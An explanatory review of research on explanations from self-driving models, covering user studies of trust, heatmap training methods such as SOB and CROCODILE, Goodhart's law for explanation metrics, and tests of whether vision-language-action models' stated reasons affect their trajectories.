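A persuasive and faithful heatmap can still mislead people, because they infer things from it that it doesn't show. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this with 200 online participants and four kinds of explanation. They used a logistic regression and a decision tree, which are simple enough for the explanations to be faithful by construction. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it conveyed and one about something it left unspecified.

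Feature importance and pictures of the model's decision boundary were the easiest to understand, but people also over-interpreted them most often, and those who did were overconfident. A heatmap is a form of feature importance. If it is red over the van, a driver may well conclude that the model has recognized that the van is blocking the lane, but the heatmap doesn't show whether it has.

Showing the prediction beside the heatmap would help people notice when the model has misjudged an object. So would keeping the direction of each score and using a second colour for features that counted against an action. If the van appeared in the colour for "counts in favour of steering right", a driver would see the mistake at once.

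### Good driving with a bad explanation

Case 2 has a cost for passengers too, and Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, measured it with explanations in words. They made videos of a simulated car that always drove lawfully and well, in situations ranging from parallel parking to avoiding a collision. Each scene had three versions with identical driving. The car's explanation, which participants both read and heard, was the only difference:

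- **Accurate:** "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- **Wrong reason:** the car says it is braking for a cyclist, when the obstacle is a pedestrian.
- **Wrong action and reason:** the car says it is merging right because of a cyclist, when it is slowing for a pedestrian.

The 232 participants lived in the United States and had a mean age of 23.6. Each watched nine scenes in all three versions. The analysis covers 24 scenes, because the researchers dropped three in which the car's driving turned out to be imperfect. These are the mean scores out of 10:

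| Outcome | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Choosing to rely on the car | 3.65 | 2.43 | 1.60 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All differences between versions are significant at *p* < 0.001. The second row is a yes-or-no choice rescaled to 10, so participants went from relying on the car instead of taking control in about 37 percent of choices to 16 percent.

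The result in the last row surprised Kaufman and colleagues because the driving was the same. In their statistical model, confidence fell by 1.46 points when the reason was wrong and by 2.29 points when the action was wrong too. Based on the published standard errors, these drops are roughly 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations. Confidence fell by a further 0.45 points when the wrongly described action would have caused a crash had the car taken it.

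Whether participants were mistaken to lose confidence in the car depends on whether the explanation is faithful. If the explanation mentions a cyclist because the driving system mistook a pedestrian for one, the error is evidence of a real weakness that might matter in another scene, and lower confidence is reasonable. An error made by a separate program that writes the explanations is not evidence about the driving, but passengers can't tell the two kinds of error apart.

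The study's design may partly explain the size of the effect. Everyone saw each scene three times with only the explanation changing, which made the study's purpose easy to guess and the errors more noticeable than they would be on a single journey. Participants later rated explanation accuracy as more important to their decisions than the car's driving ability, and Kaufman and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the errors were so noticeable. Participants' trust in automated cars in general hardly changed over the experiment. The only significant change was that they felt they understood less well why such cars make their decisions.

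Since the car never made a driving mistake, the study compares only case 1 with case 2. It can't show whether a convincing explanation would have led people to trust bad driving.

### Explanations in a real self-driving car

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, studied a car that behaved oddly. The researchers, from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, built a method called CW-Net (concept-wrapper network) and tested it in one of Motional's vehicles. The car is modular, with a perception system that passes a list of detected objects to a neural planner. CW-Net explains the planner using concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", each with a percentage.

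The original planner considers 146 candidate trajectories. It encodes each trajectory τ_i together with the scene *h*, and a final layer *R* scores how closely the trajectory resembles human driving. The car takes the one with the highest score. CW-Net replaces the final layer with a concept classifier *C* followed by a new scoring layer *R*′:

original: *r*_i = *R*(*E*(*h*, τ_i))

CW-Net: *r*′_i = *R*′(*C*(*E*(*h*, τ_i)))

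The new layer ranks the candidates using only the concept scores. Kenny and colleagues trained it to copy the original planner's choices, which it did about 95 percent of the time on held-out data. Valeo (2025) lists lower driving accuracy as a possible drawback of models designed to explain their decisions in words, but in simulation CW-Net's driving results differed from the original planner's by less than 1 percent.

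This is a strong form of faithfulness, but it applies only to the numbers, which affect the decision. The names given to those numbers often misdescribe the scene. On held-out data, the concepts had an average precision of 23 percent and recall of 77 percent. For "close to another vehicle", defined as within three metres, precision was 10 percent, so no vehicle was that close in nine out of ten cases where the concept was active.

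The display also shows concepts only for the winning trajectory. A concept that scores the same for all 146 candidates can't by itself explain why one of them won, even if its percentage is high.

#### Three surprises on a test site

Kenny and colleagues describe three situations from a closed course or private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel.

In the first test, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up zone, and the driver blamed the zone. The display showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked cars, the percentage for that concept fell and the car set off. This test used a variant in which the concept classifier runs alongside the planner without affecting its choices. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that this variant may be less faithful.

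In the second case, the car stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place with the same concept active. This case is the best evidence of the three because the researchers changed the scene and checked the explanation against what the car did.

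In the third, the car always stopped safely for a cyclist, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 percent. The driver noticed and began switching on self-driving mode at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the planner had been choosing trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car. Before that analysis, the low reading was weak evidence that the planner ignored cyclists. The classifier for the cyclist concept had an F1 score of zero on held-out data, so it would give a low reading whether or not the original planner took cyclists into account.

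In the four-case table, a driver watches the car correctly stop for a cyclist. The unpersuasive explanation of this stop was useful, while one that read "close to cyclist, 90%" would have been thoroughly persuasive but not useful.

#### The online study

To test whether the effect extended beyond a few drivers, Kenny and colleagues showed videos of the three situations to 120 people recruited online. One group saw the CW-Net explanation. The control group was told only that the car had learned to drive from human experts. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the safety driver's original, mistaken account.

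Agreement averaged 3.37 with the CW-Net explanation and 5.46 without it. The overall difference was 1.58 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), which is very large. By situation, it was 0.83 for the parked cars, 1.04 for the cone and 1.39 for the cyclist.

The study measured how far people gave up a wrong belief after they had just read a different explanation. Someone who has seen "approaching stopped vehicle" on the screen will naturally doubt that the cone was to blame. Kenny and colleagues didn't ask whether people agreed with the new explanation because that would have been too leading, but the question they did ask is also somewhat leading.

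In a fourth situation, which the researchers left out of the results, the car braked for no visible reason while the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" was active. The explanation again had a significant effect on participants. Later analysis found that the concept hadn't caused the braking. The fault was in the part of the planner that generates candidate trajectories, which comes before the concepts. The study's measure still counted the explanation as a success, even though it was wrong about the cause.

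Tomov (2026) therefore goes too far in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's own account of the work, by writing, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it." That was false in the fourth situation and for the cyclist. CW-Net is faithful to how the planner ranks its candidates, but other parts of the car can also make it brake.

The work appeared in *Nature* in September 2026 and included larger online studies based on driving in Las Vegas. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the explanations significantly improved participants' ability to predict what the car would do, though the article gives no effect size. That ability is a better outcome to measure than disagreement with a driver's mistaken account.

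### Rating an explanation or predicting the model

A prediction test checks whether an explanation taught someone anything about the model by comparing their predictions with what the model actually does. A rating records what they think of the explanation, and the two measures can give different results. Xuan and colleagues describe an earlier study of a university admissions algorithm in which showing people how the algorithm worked improved their measured understanding but not their sense of having understood it. Kaufman and colleagues' participants lowered their ratings of driving that hadn't changed. These results give little reason to treat ratings as a measure of understanding.

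Prediction tests need care, though, because people can do well by assuming that the model is competent. Suppose a model answers whether steering left is available in 100 scenes and is wrong in 20. Participants who see no explanation and always predict the correct answer are right about the model 80 percent of the time, and they miss every mistake. Two invented explanations might then give these results:

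| | No explanation | Explanation P | Explanation Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's mistakes predicted (of 20) | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Model's correct answers predicted (of 80) | 80 | 75 | 62 |
| Total (of 100) | 80 | 85 | 76 |
| Average of the two rates | 50% | 72% | 74% |

Q is worse than no explanation by the total, but the best of the three by the average of the two rates. A safety driver, whose job is to catch mistakes, might prefer Q, while a passenger who would grab the wheel at every false alarm is better off with P. Researchers should report the two rates separately and include enough mistakes to estimate the first one properly.

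The explanation may also reveal the answer. A caption that begins with "Braking" reveals what the car is about to do, and a heatmap for "steering left is not available" can do the same if its title includes those words. Participants would then predict perfectly without learning how the model works. One solution is to show explanations for some scenes, then ask for predictions on new scenes without explanations. The Valeo study of edited scenes also measured prediction, and the group that saw the edits predicted better.

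Another solution is to ask people about a change to the scene, such as whether the car will still stop if someone removes the cone. People would find this harder to answer by assuming that the model is competent, and a signal that only warns of mistakes, like the patch of sky, wouldn't help them much. This test also uses the same edited images as the faithfulness tests, so a researcher can compare people's predictions with the model's measured response. For the Nagoya models, drivers could study heatmaps, then look at a street with a van in the right-hand lane and predict whether the model's answer for steering right would change without the van.

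## Training models to give explanations people accept

A researcher who knows what kind of heatmap drivers prefer can train a driving model to produce it. In *Toward Explainable End-to-End Driving Models*, Zhang and colleagues recommend, as a general strategy, finding a measure of how acceptable explanations are to people and training the model to score well on it. They prefer this to building an object detector into the driving model, which they consider a return to hand-designed systems.

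### Rewarding a few clear objects

Their design, Simplified Objectification Branches (SOB), adds three parts to an ordinary network such as ResNet-18. One, an attention mechanism, computes a mask for the network's last layer of features and multiplies the features by it. The network predicts the three driving actions from these masked features, which are also shown in the heatmap.

Another part, the objectification branch, predicts which pixels belong to vehicles, pedestrians, lanes, traffic lights and other road objects. A Dice loss compares its prediction with the annotators' mask:

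Dice loss = 1 − 2 × overlap / (predicted area + true area)

If the branch marks 100 pixels, the objects fill 100 pixels and 80 of these coincide, the loss is 0.2.

The simplification branch pushes the heatmap towards a few objects:

1. Add up the masked features at each position and enlarge the result to the size of the image.
2. Keep the area where the value is at least 0.5.
3. Score each object by the intersection over union of this area and the object's box.
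4. Take the 70 percent of objects with the highest scores and compute the standard deviation *σ* of those scores.

The spread loss is −*σ*, so lowering it spreads the scores out. The network learns from all three losses together:

*L* = 1 × *L*_actions + 1 × *L*_objects + 0.02 × *L*_spread

The standard deviation of scores between 0 and 1 is highest when half are 0 and half are 1. Zhang and colleagues didn't want half of everything on the road to count as important, so they left out the lowest 30 percent of scores before calculating the standard deviation.

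In a scene with seven objects, this leaves about five scores. Here are three invented heatmaps for such a scene:

| Heatmap | Five highest scores | *σ* | 0.02 × *L*_spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered | 0.25, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.001 |
| Two clear objects | 0.50, 0.40, 0.05, 0, 0 | 0.22 | −0.004 |
| One clear object | 0.90, 0.05, 0, 0, 0 | 0.36 | −0.007 |

The loss favours clearer heatmaps, as intended, but it also favours highlighting one object over two, because step 3 compares each box with the whole highlighted area. A heatmap that exactly covers two equally large boxes gives each a score of only 0.5, and if no boxes overlap, the scores can't add up to more than 1. This works when a red light alone determines what the car should do, but not on a street with a double yellow line on the left and a van on the right, where a good explanation needs both.

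Small objects also score poorly. The last layer of ResNet-18 divides the 224 by 224 pixel input image into a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each covering 1,024 pixels. A traffic light of 20 by 50 pixels in the original camera frame shrinks to about 54 pixels, so highlighting the one cell that contains the light gives it a score of about 0.05. A nearby car of 400 by 300 pixels has the area of about six cells and can score far higher. The spread loss therefore probably pulls the heatmap towards large, nearby objects, much as occlusion does. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, however, their model's heatmap does mark a red light.

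The published formula would also give gradient descent no signal from the spread loss, because the cut-off in step 2 has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The researchers presumably used a smoother version, since the heatmaps were simpler than with attention alone.

SOB extends a design that members of the group published in 2023, which combined an attention mechanism (the "refinement branch") with an objectification branch but had no spread loss. When Zhang and colleagues tested the parts separately, the objectification branch alone did not raise the objectification degree, the share of a heatmap's importance that falls on road objects. They suspect this branch finds objects using the network's early layers, while the heatmap shows the last layer. If so, a network can learn where objects are without highlighting them in its explanation.

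### Separating an object from its surroundings

*CROCODILE* changes the network at an earlier stage. A driving network usually starts from one that has already learned to classify photographs, and then learns the driving task. Zhang and colleagues insert another round of training between these two, using about 200,000 BDD-100K images with boxes around objects but no driving labels. It works like this:

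1. Cut the largest object, say a red car, out of the image, enlarge it and run it through one copy of the network. This gives features of the car alone.
2. Run the whole image through a second copy and cut out the part of the feature map where the car is. These features may contain traces of the surroundings.
3. Cut out another part of the same size, shifted by 25 to 50 percent of the box's width and height.
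4. Average each set of features into a vector and compare the vectors by cosine similarity.

The loss is

*L* = 2 + *S*₋ − *S*₊

where *S*₊ is the similarity between the car alone and the car in the scene, and *S*₋ is the similarity between the car alone and the shifted part. If *S*₊ rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and *S*₋ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the loss falls from 1.9 to 1.3. Without *S*₋, the network could reach a perfect *S*₊ by producing the same features for every image.

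Training on a randomly chosen object gave a lower objectification degree than training on the largest one, and training on a random piece of the image gave the lowest of the three. Ordinary object detection training also helped less, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the network needs to preserve the important objects rather than all of them.

In the group's rating experiment with five drivers, a plain attention model had the lowest average rating, 2.48. The same model averaged 2.70 with an objectification branch and 3.44 with *CROCODILE*.

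### What happened to accuracy

Longer extra training raised the objectification degree but lowered the driving model's accuracy. This happened with every network and attention design tested, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off.

SOB, by contrast, predicted the available actions more accurately than the plain network, the attention-only network and the 2023 design on all five base networks that Zhang and colleagues tried. They also found no solid evidence of a trade-off when they changed the weight of the spread loss. They think this is because the BDD-3AA answers depend on only a few objects, so a model that concentrates on those loses no accuracy. In a task where every object matters, they think the plain network might be more accurate but harder to explain.

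This can't be the whole explanation, because *CROCODILE* lost accuracy on the same task. One difference is that SOB trains on objects and actions together, so the action loss can counteract any change that hurts the predictions, while the extra training in *CROCODILE* uses no driving labels. That training also aims to keep everything around the largest object out of that object's features. The boxes that BDD-100K provides for every frame cover moving objects, so a double yellow line is never the object to preserve, even though it may determine whether the car can steer left.

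Zhang and colleagues also gave SOB more information to learn from by training it on the location of each object as well as the action labels. Extra labels often improve predictions on a dataset as small as BDD-3AA, which has only 500 clips, whether or not they make the model easier to understand. Reporting the accuracy of a network with only the objectification branch would help show whether the extra labels improved SOB's predictions, because that network gets most of those labels but its heatmaps did not improve.

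### Is attention faithful by construction?

If drivers rate a model's heatmaps higher after this kind of training, the model may have come to depend on the objects they care about, or only the attention mask may have changed. Zhang and colleagues don't see the second possibility as a problem. They conclude that explanations made from the masked features are faithful because the prediction uses those features directly.

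A heatmap can highlight a region that contributes nothing to the output, because later parts of the network decide how much each masked feature counts. Suppose the final layer adds up two features with weights of +1 and −1. Their masked values are 3 and 3 at a cell over a car, and 2 and 0 at a cell over a shop sign. The heatmap adds the values without the weights, so the car gets 6 and the sign gets 2. With the weights, the car contributes 3 − 3 = 0 to the output and the sign contributes 2. Drivers would see the car highlighted in red and approve of the explanation, although the output depended on the sign.

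The features have also mixed information from different parts of the image before the mask is applied. A cell's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. In the last layer of ResNet-18 it measures 435 by 435 pixels, which is larger than the entire 224 by 224 image used here. A cell over the car can therefore carry information about a traffic light across the street. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it an assumption that each cell reflects the pixels beneath it.

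In practice there is less mixing than these sizes suggest. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) draws on earlier work showing that a cell's effective receptive field is shaped like a bell curve, so pixels near the centre count most. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014) found that features carry local information at a much finer scale than their receptive fields. An attention heatmap probably highlights roughly the right area most of the time, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

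*CROCODILE* is designed to reduce how much an object's surroundings leak into its features, so it assumes that they do. If it succeeds, its heatmaps may be more faithful than those of the baselines, at least for large objects. A researcher could check this by changing the background around a car and measuring how much the features at the car's position change.

Researchers in language processing have argued for years over whether attention explains a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found alternative attention weights that highlighted entirely different words but gave practically the same output. Even shuffling the weights at random often changed little. Attention did better on these tests in simple networks that don't mix information between words before applying attention. This is a reason for caution about attention in the last layer of an image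 network, where information from different parts of the image has already been mixed.

The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes the replies. Serrano and Smith found that the words with the most attention usually affect the output more than those with the least, but that changing a decision often requires removing many words. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that a model with uniform attention does about as well on some datasets, so attention isn't needed there. They also found it hard to train a model to make similar predictions with very different attention, though results varied by task. They argued that attention can be one explanation among several. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), theory has not settled the debate.

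The shuffling test is easy to run on a driving model. A researcher replaces the mask with a uniform or shuffled one and reruns the rest of the network. If the three answers stay the same, the mask explains little about them. If they change, the result is harder to interpret, because the network was not trained on features with such a mask.

*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), a language study, tested what happens when researchers train attention to look right. On one dataset, people judged the trained attention sensible 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.9 percent for ordinary attention. When they compared the two, they preferred the trained version 34.7 percent of the time and the ordinary one 18.0 percent, with the rest ties. But someone checking words in order of trained attention would have needed about 17 tries on average to find the most influential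 one, more than in random order.

### When the score becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who in 1975 described how monetary statistics became unreliable after central banks adopted them as targets. The law applies especially to machine learning, where training means optimising a number.

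Training models for a high objectification degree can make a high value almost useless as evidence that a model relies on road objects. Suppose, using invented figures, that without such training 80 percent of the models that rely on road objects have a high value, and so do 20 percent of those that don't. Observing a high value then multiplies the odds that a model relies on road objects by four. If researchers train every model for a high value and the shares rise to 98 and 90 percent, observing one multiplies the odds by only 1.09.

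In the SOB study, the training target and the evaluation measure are nearly the same. Training maximised the standard deviation of the top 70 percent of the objects' scores. Zhang and colleagues then evaluated the heatmaps partly by "simplification degree", defined as 100 times the standard deviation of all the objects' scores. A higher simplification degree shows that the training worked, but not that people understand the model better.

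*CROCODILE* is less exposed to this problem because its extra training never uses the heatmap. Neither method used drivers' ratings in training, so the ratings are still independent evidence of persuasibility. But the ratings can't show whether the model changed, because the drivers saw only the heatmap and the road.

Faithfulness scores can fail in the same way. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that simple methods can substantially improve scores on standard tests of explanations, sometimes to near-optimal levels, without making the explanations more faithful in any reasonable sense.

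The usual remedy is to test on something that the training didn't use. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) searches for the explanation that scores best on two measures, then evaluates it on four others. That explanation did well on three, but a random explanation scored best on the fourth, so held-out measures need checking too.

For a driving model, the best held-out test is probably realistic editing of the scene. Before and after the special training, the researcher removes road objects and pieces of background, one at a time, and records how much the model's outputs change. The share of the total change that comes from road objects can then be compared with the objectification degree:

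| Invented result | Objectification degree | Share of output change due to road objects |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| After, if the model changed | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| After, if only the heatmap changed | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The edits should include objects left out of the object masks during training. For example, if researchers leave out traffic lights, they can later check whether the model and its heatmaps still respond to a red light.

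Dembinsky and colleagues suggest a more drastic experiment, training models to give deliberately uninformative or implausible explanations. If a driving network can learn to highlight the sky while its answers stay the same, its heatmaps can't be trusted to show what it uses. They leave this experiment to future work. Their own results come from shortcuts they planted in simple images, so natural shortcuts may behave differently.

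### Learning from human gaze

Some recent studies train a driving model on human attention and then check how it drives, which is closer to a held-out test. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS*, recorded the gaze of 20 people driving in a virtual-reality simulator and trained a network to predict where people look. They used the network's predictions to guide a driving agent that learned by trial and error. For the first 500 steps, the agent's loss included a KL divergence between its attention and the predicted human attention. After that, the agent could shift its attention freely.

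In a left-turn task, agents with and without this guidance both succeeded 71 percent of the time in the town where they had trained. In a new town, the guided agents succeeded 65 percent of the time and the unguided ones 33 percent. In one example, the unguided agent's attention was on the pavement rather than the oncoming cars. The difference in success rates is better evidence than any heatmap that the guidance changed the model, because a change to the attention map alone would not be expected to improve driving in the new town. However, success rates varied widely between the five training runs of each method, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

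The guidance may not have had to come from people. In four tasks with hidden pedestrians or cars, Zhuang and colleagues also tried guiding the agent with machine-computed heatmaps and with random masks. The average success rates were 75 percent with human attention, 72 percent with machine heatmaps, 51 percent with random masks and 56 percent with no guidance, so machine heatmaps achieved most of the improvement without any human gaze data.

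Eighty people also watched videos of three agents with their attention maps. They ranked the guided agent best on average for how easy it was to understand and how well it met their expectations. But the guided agent also drove better, and the videos showed the driving and the attention together. Showing the same drive with different attention maps would separate the effect of the maps from the effect of the driving.

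### Spreading features across the scene

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's approach uses no human attention or object labels. Their diversity loss encourages the network's feature maps to respond to different parts of the image. It scales each map's responses to add up to 1, takes the strongest response of any map at each position, and rewards a high total across positions. Two equally active maps that peak at the same spot give a total of about 1, and two that peak at different spots give about 2.

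On a set of simulated routes, the average driving score rose from 53.1 to 61.9 out of 100. The heatmaps also covered much more of the pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. In one town, coverage of these objects' area rose from 9 to 30 percent. The training loss had not used the objects' bounding boxes, so the model had not been trained directly on this measure.

The highlighted area seems mainly to have grown, although Mirzaie and Rosenhahn conclude that the features became better localised. Coverage more than tripled while the share of the highlighted area that fell on objects stayed at about 2 percent, so the highlighted area must have grown by roughly the same factor as coverage. In their supplement, the heatmap's intersection over union with the road surface rose from 0.01 to 0.30 in that town, which also suggests that the area grew.

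They also argue that better interpretability goes with better driving. The supplement tests six weights for the diversity loss, and four of them gave a driving score below the original model's 53.1. The improvement depended on finding the right weight, and they looked for it on the same routes they used for evaluation. The heatmap method, EigenCAM, is also a limitation. It shows the dominant pattern in the last layer's features without taking the output into account, so it can't show which of those features affected the steering.

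### Choosing one object before planning

*FocusDrive* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model, which accepts images and text, to identify an important object as part of planning. In scenes that call for it, the model first describes one object and points to its position in the image, then writes an action plan and a trajectory. To create training examples, software narrowed down the candidate objects, and an annotator then picked the one that best explained the driving decision in 13.1 percent of the training scenes.

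On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned trajectories from 0 to 100 for safety, comfort and progress, this model scored 91.1, compared with 90.2 for a version that reasoned only in text. The pointer has some effect on the plan beyond giving a location. Before the final stage of training, the model scored 88.9 when the pointer included the visual features of the chosen spot and 88.6 when it included only the position.

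In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of model to predict drivers' gaze, and it did better than earlier methods on most measures. This does not show that the planner attends to the places drivers look at, because the gaze model and the planner are different networks with different training.

The explicit pointer makes one faithfulness test unusually easy. A researcher can force the model to point to another object, such as a parked car instead of a crossing pedestrian, and let it continue from there. If the trajectory stays the same, the model has learned to point to the object people would choose, but its plan doesn't depend on where it points.

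## Explanations that driving models give in words

*FocusDrive*'s model describes an object in words before it plans, and many recent driving models give similar explanations. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and text, writes a sentence such as "braking because the pedestrian is crossing", and outputs a trajectory. Like a heatmap, the sentence marks part of the input as important, and a driver can agree or disagree.

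A sentence can convey more than a heatmap because it names the action and describes what the object is doing. For example, "moving right because the van is far away" would reveal that a model has misjudged the van's distance, which a heatmap can't show. A driver can therefore object to the choice of object, its description or the action. Researchers can't separate these objections if they ask only whether the explanation is good.

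The drawback is that a network learns to write reasons from examples that people or other language models wrote. It can learn which reasons usually go with braking and produce a convincing one whether or not that reason affected the trajectory.

### Introspective explanations and rationalisations

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) distinguished introspective explanations, which draw on the internal state of the system that drives the car, from rationalisations, which justify the car's action after the fact. Kim and colleagues thought rationalisations could help passengers accept a car but would be less useful for understanding what causes its behaviour.

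They built both kinds. A controller predicted the car's acceleration and change of course from dashcam video, using an attention map over the image. A separate network received these predictions and wrote a description of the action and a reason for it. It came in three versions:

- The strongly aligned version wrote from the image regions the controller attended to.
- The weakly aligned version had its own attention map, and training penalised the KL divergence between this map and the controller's.
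- The rationalising version had its own attention map and no such penalty.

In one clip, the controller attended to the car in front, and the aligned versions explained that this car was moving slowly. The rationalising version did not mention the car and gave a right turn as the reason.

Three people judged each version's explanations for 250 clips, and an explanation counted as correct if at least two of them accepted it. The weakly aligned version scored 66.0 percent, the rationalising version 64.0 and the strongly aligned version 62.4. Each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the judges showed no clear preference. The strongly aligned version had the closest tie to the controller, but the judges couldn't see what the controller had used.

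The training data have the same limitation. Annotators watched videos of other people driving, imagined they were driving instructors, and wrote down why the driver had acted. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these reasons are rationalisations. A network trained on them learns how observers explain driving, and comparing its sentences with more of these annotations measures how well it agrees with observers.

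Even the aligned explanations are less introspective than their name suggests. Kim and colleagues note that a region can receive attention without affecting the controller's output. The explanation also came after the action, so it could not have influenced what the model did. Many newer models write the reason first, so it may influence the action, but it doesn't have to.

### What people accept as a good reason

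Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, studied which reasons people give and which they like. They made short bird's-eye animations of 14 driving scenarios, and 54 people each watched seven of them and explained what a blue car did. Besides a plain description, the researchers asked for three kinds of explanation, which for a car that stops at a crossing might be:

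- **Purpose:** it stopped to let the pedestrians cross.
- **Mechanism:** it stopped because pedestrians were at the crossing.
- **Counterfactual:** without the pedestrians, it would have driven on.

Another 382 people then rated 986 of these explanations. The resulting dataset is called HEADD. Gyevnar and colleagues averaged the ratings for satisfaction, detail and completeness into a quality score. Explanations by purpose and by mechanism both scored slightly higher than counterfactual ones, with regression coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10 on a five-point scale.

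The best predictor of an explanation's quality was how strongly raters felt that it referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. This was true even of explanations written for the other prompts. The lead over other predictors was modest. On its own, this measure correlated with satisfaction at 0.31, compared with 0.32 for references to the road layout or traffic laws. Telling half the writers that the car drove itself made no detectable difference to the ratings.

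The counterfactual explanations may have scored lower partly because writers were prompted to describe changes to the scenario that would make the car act differently, while raters judged how well the answer explained what the car actually did.

HEADD measures how good people think explanations are. It can't show whether an explanation is true of a driving model, because the study didn't use one. The people who wrote the explanations inferred the car's purpose from its movements in an animation.

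Following these preferences could make a model's explanations harder to check. An engineer can test the claim "Without the pedestrians, the car would have driven on" by removing the pedestrians. "The car stopped to keep the pedestrians safe" may please passengers more, but it is much less clear what result would prove it wrong. A manufacturer could tell passengers the purpose and have engineers test the corresponding counterfactual.

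### Does the sentence depend on the image?

A simple check is to take the image away. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, asked 12 vision-language models about road scenes under 17 conditions. The images were clear, completely black, or degraded in one of 15 ways, such as by fog, motion blur or a failed camera. The benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 question-answer pairs. A language model graded the answers out of 100 for correctness, coherence and how well the explanation fitted the answer.

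| Model | Planning, clear image | Planning, black image | Prediction, clear image | Prediction, black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.75 | 73.21 | 51.30 | 49.05 |
| DriveLM | 68.71 | 65.24 | 44.33 | 4.70 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 61.30 | 53.35 | 49.35 | 5.57 |

Without any images, GPT-4o kept about 96 percent of its score both for planning and for predicting how other road users would move. The other two models kept most of their planning scores but almost none of their prediction scores. Xie and colleagues think the models rely instead on general knowledge and on clues in the question, such as which camera an object appeared in. Advice to keep a safe distance suits almost any street, so a driver who read it beside the clear image would have little reason to object.

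When the images were damaged, people's score on questions about the car's own steering and speed fell from 69.5 to 54.1, while GPT-4o's fell only from 45.4 to 44.3.

These models are old, so the figures probably don't describe current ones, but anyone can repeat the black-image test on a new model in an afternoon. Passing the test doesn't establish that a model's explanations are true, because a model may need the image to recognise that a pedestrian is present and still be wrong to give the pedestrian as its reason for braking. DriveBench also tests only answers to questions, so it can't show whether a stated reason affects a trajectory.

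### Does the action depend on the sentence?

For *More Than Meets the Eye*, researchers at Nanyang Technological University trained several driving models on about 50,000 scenes. GPT-4.1 had written the example reasoning for these scenes after seeing the human driver's trajectory, so the models again learned from rationalisations. The researchers left out different inputs and compared the resulting three-second plans with what human drivers had done:

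| Version of Qwen2.5-VL | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Images, car's motion and route, with written reasoning | 92.56 |
| Images, car's motion and route, without reasoning | 92.58 |
| Car's motion and route only, without reasoning | 92.92 |
| Images only, with written reasoning | 54.56 |

The researchers trained each version separately, so the table shows that a model can score well without reasoning, but not that a model which writes reasoning ignores it. To test that, they replaced the decision in the top-row version's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene before it planned. It still scored 92.39. When they replaced the images with contradictory ones, it scored 92.36.

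They also mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded path, so a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every output they inspected, the reasoning still fitted the images but the plan followed the altered path, so a model could give correct reasons for turning left and then turn right.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four publicly released models. Any change of wording can shift a network's output a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

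effect of an edit = trajectory change after the edit − trajectory change after a paraphrase

They measured each change as the average distance between the planned positions before and after. For scale, they also blanked the cameras. These are the results for three of the models on recordings of real driving:

| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
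| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

Deleting AutoVLA's reasoning shifted the trajectory more than rewriting the decision did. The model seems to depend on having some text in that position but to make little use of its meaning. In the fourth model, ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to meaning, although the largest effect of changing its text was only a fifth of that of blanking the cameras.

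That fraction is hard to interpret because a good driving model should depend mostly on the road, and it can sensibly ignore an inserted false sentence that contradicts the cameras. A small effect is therefore weaker evidence against the original sentence than it first appears. The differences between models are more informative, because all of them were tested with the same kinds of edit.

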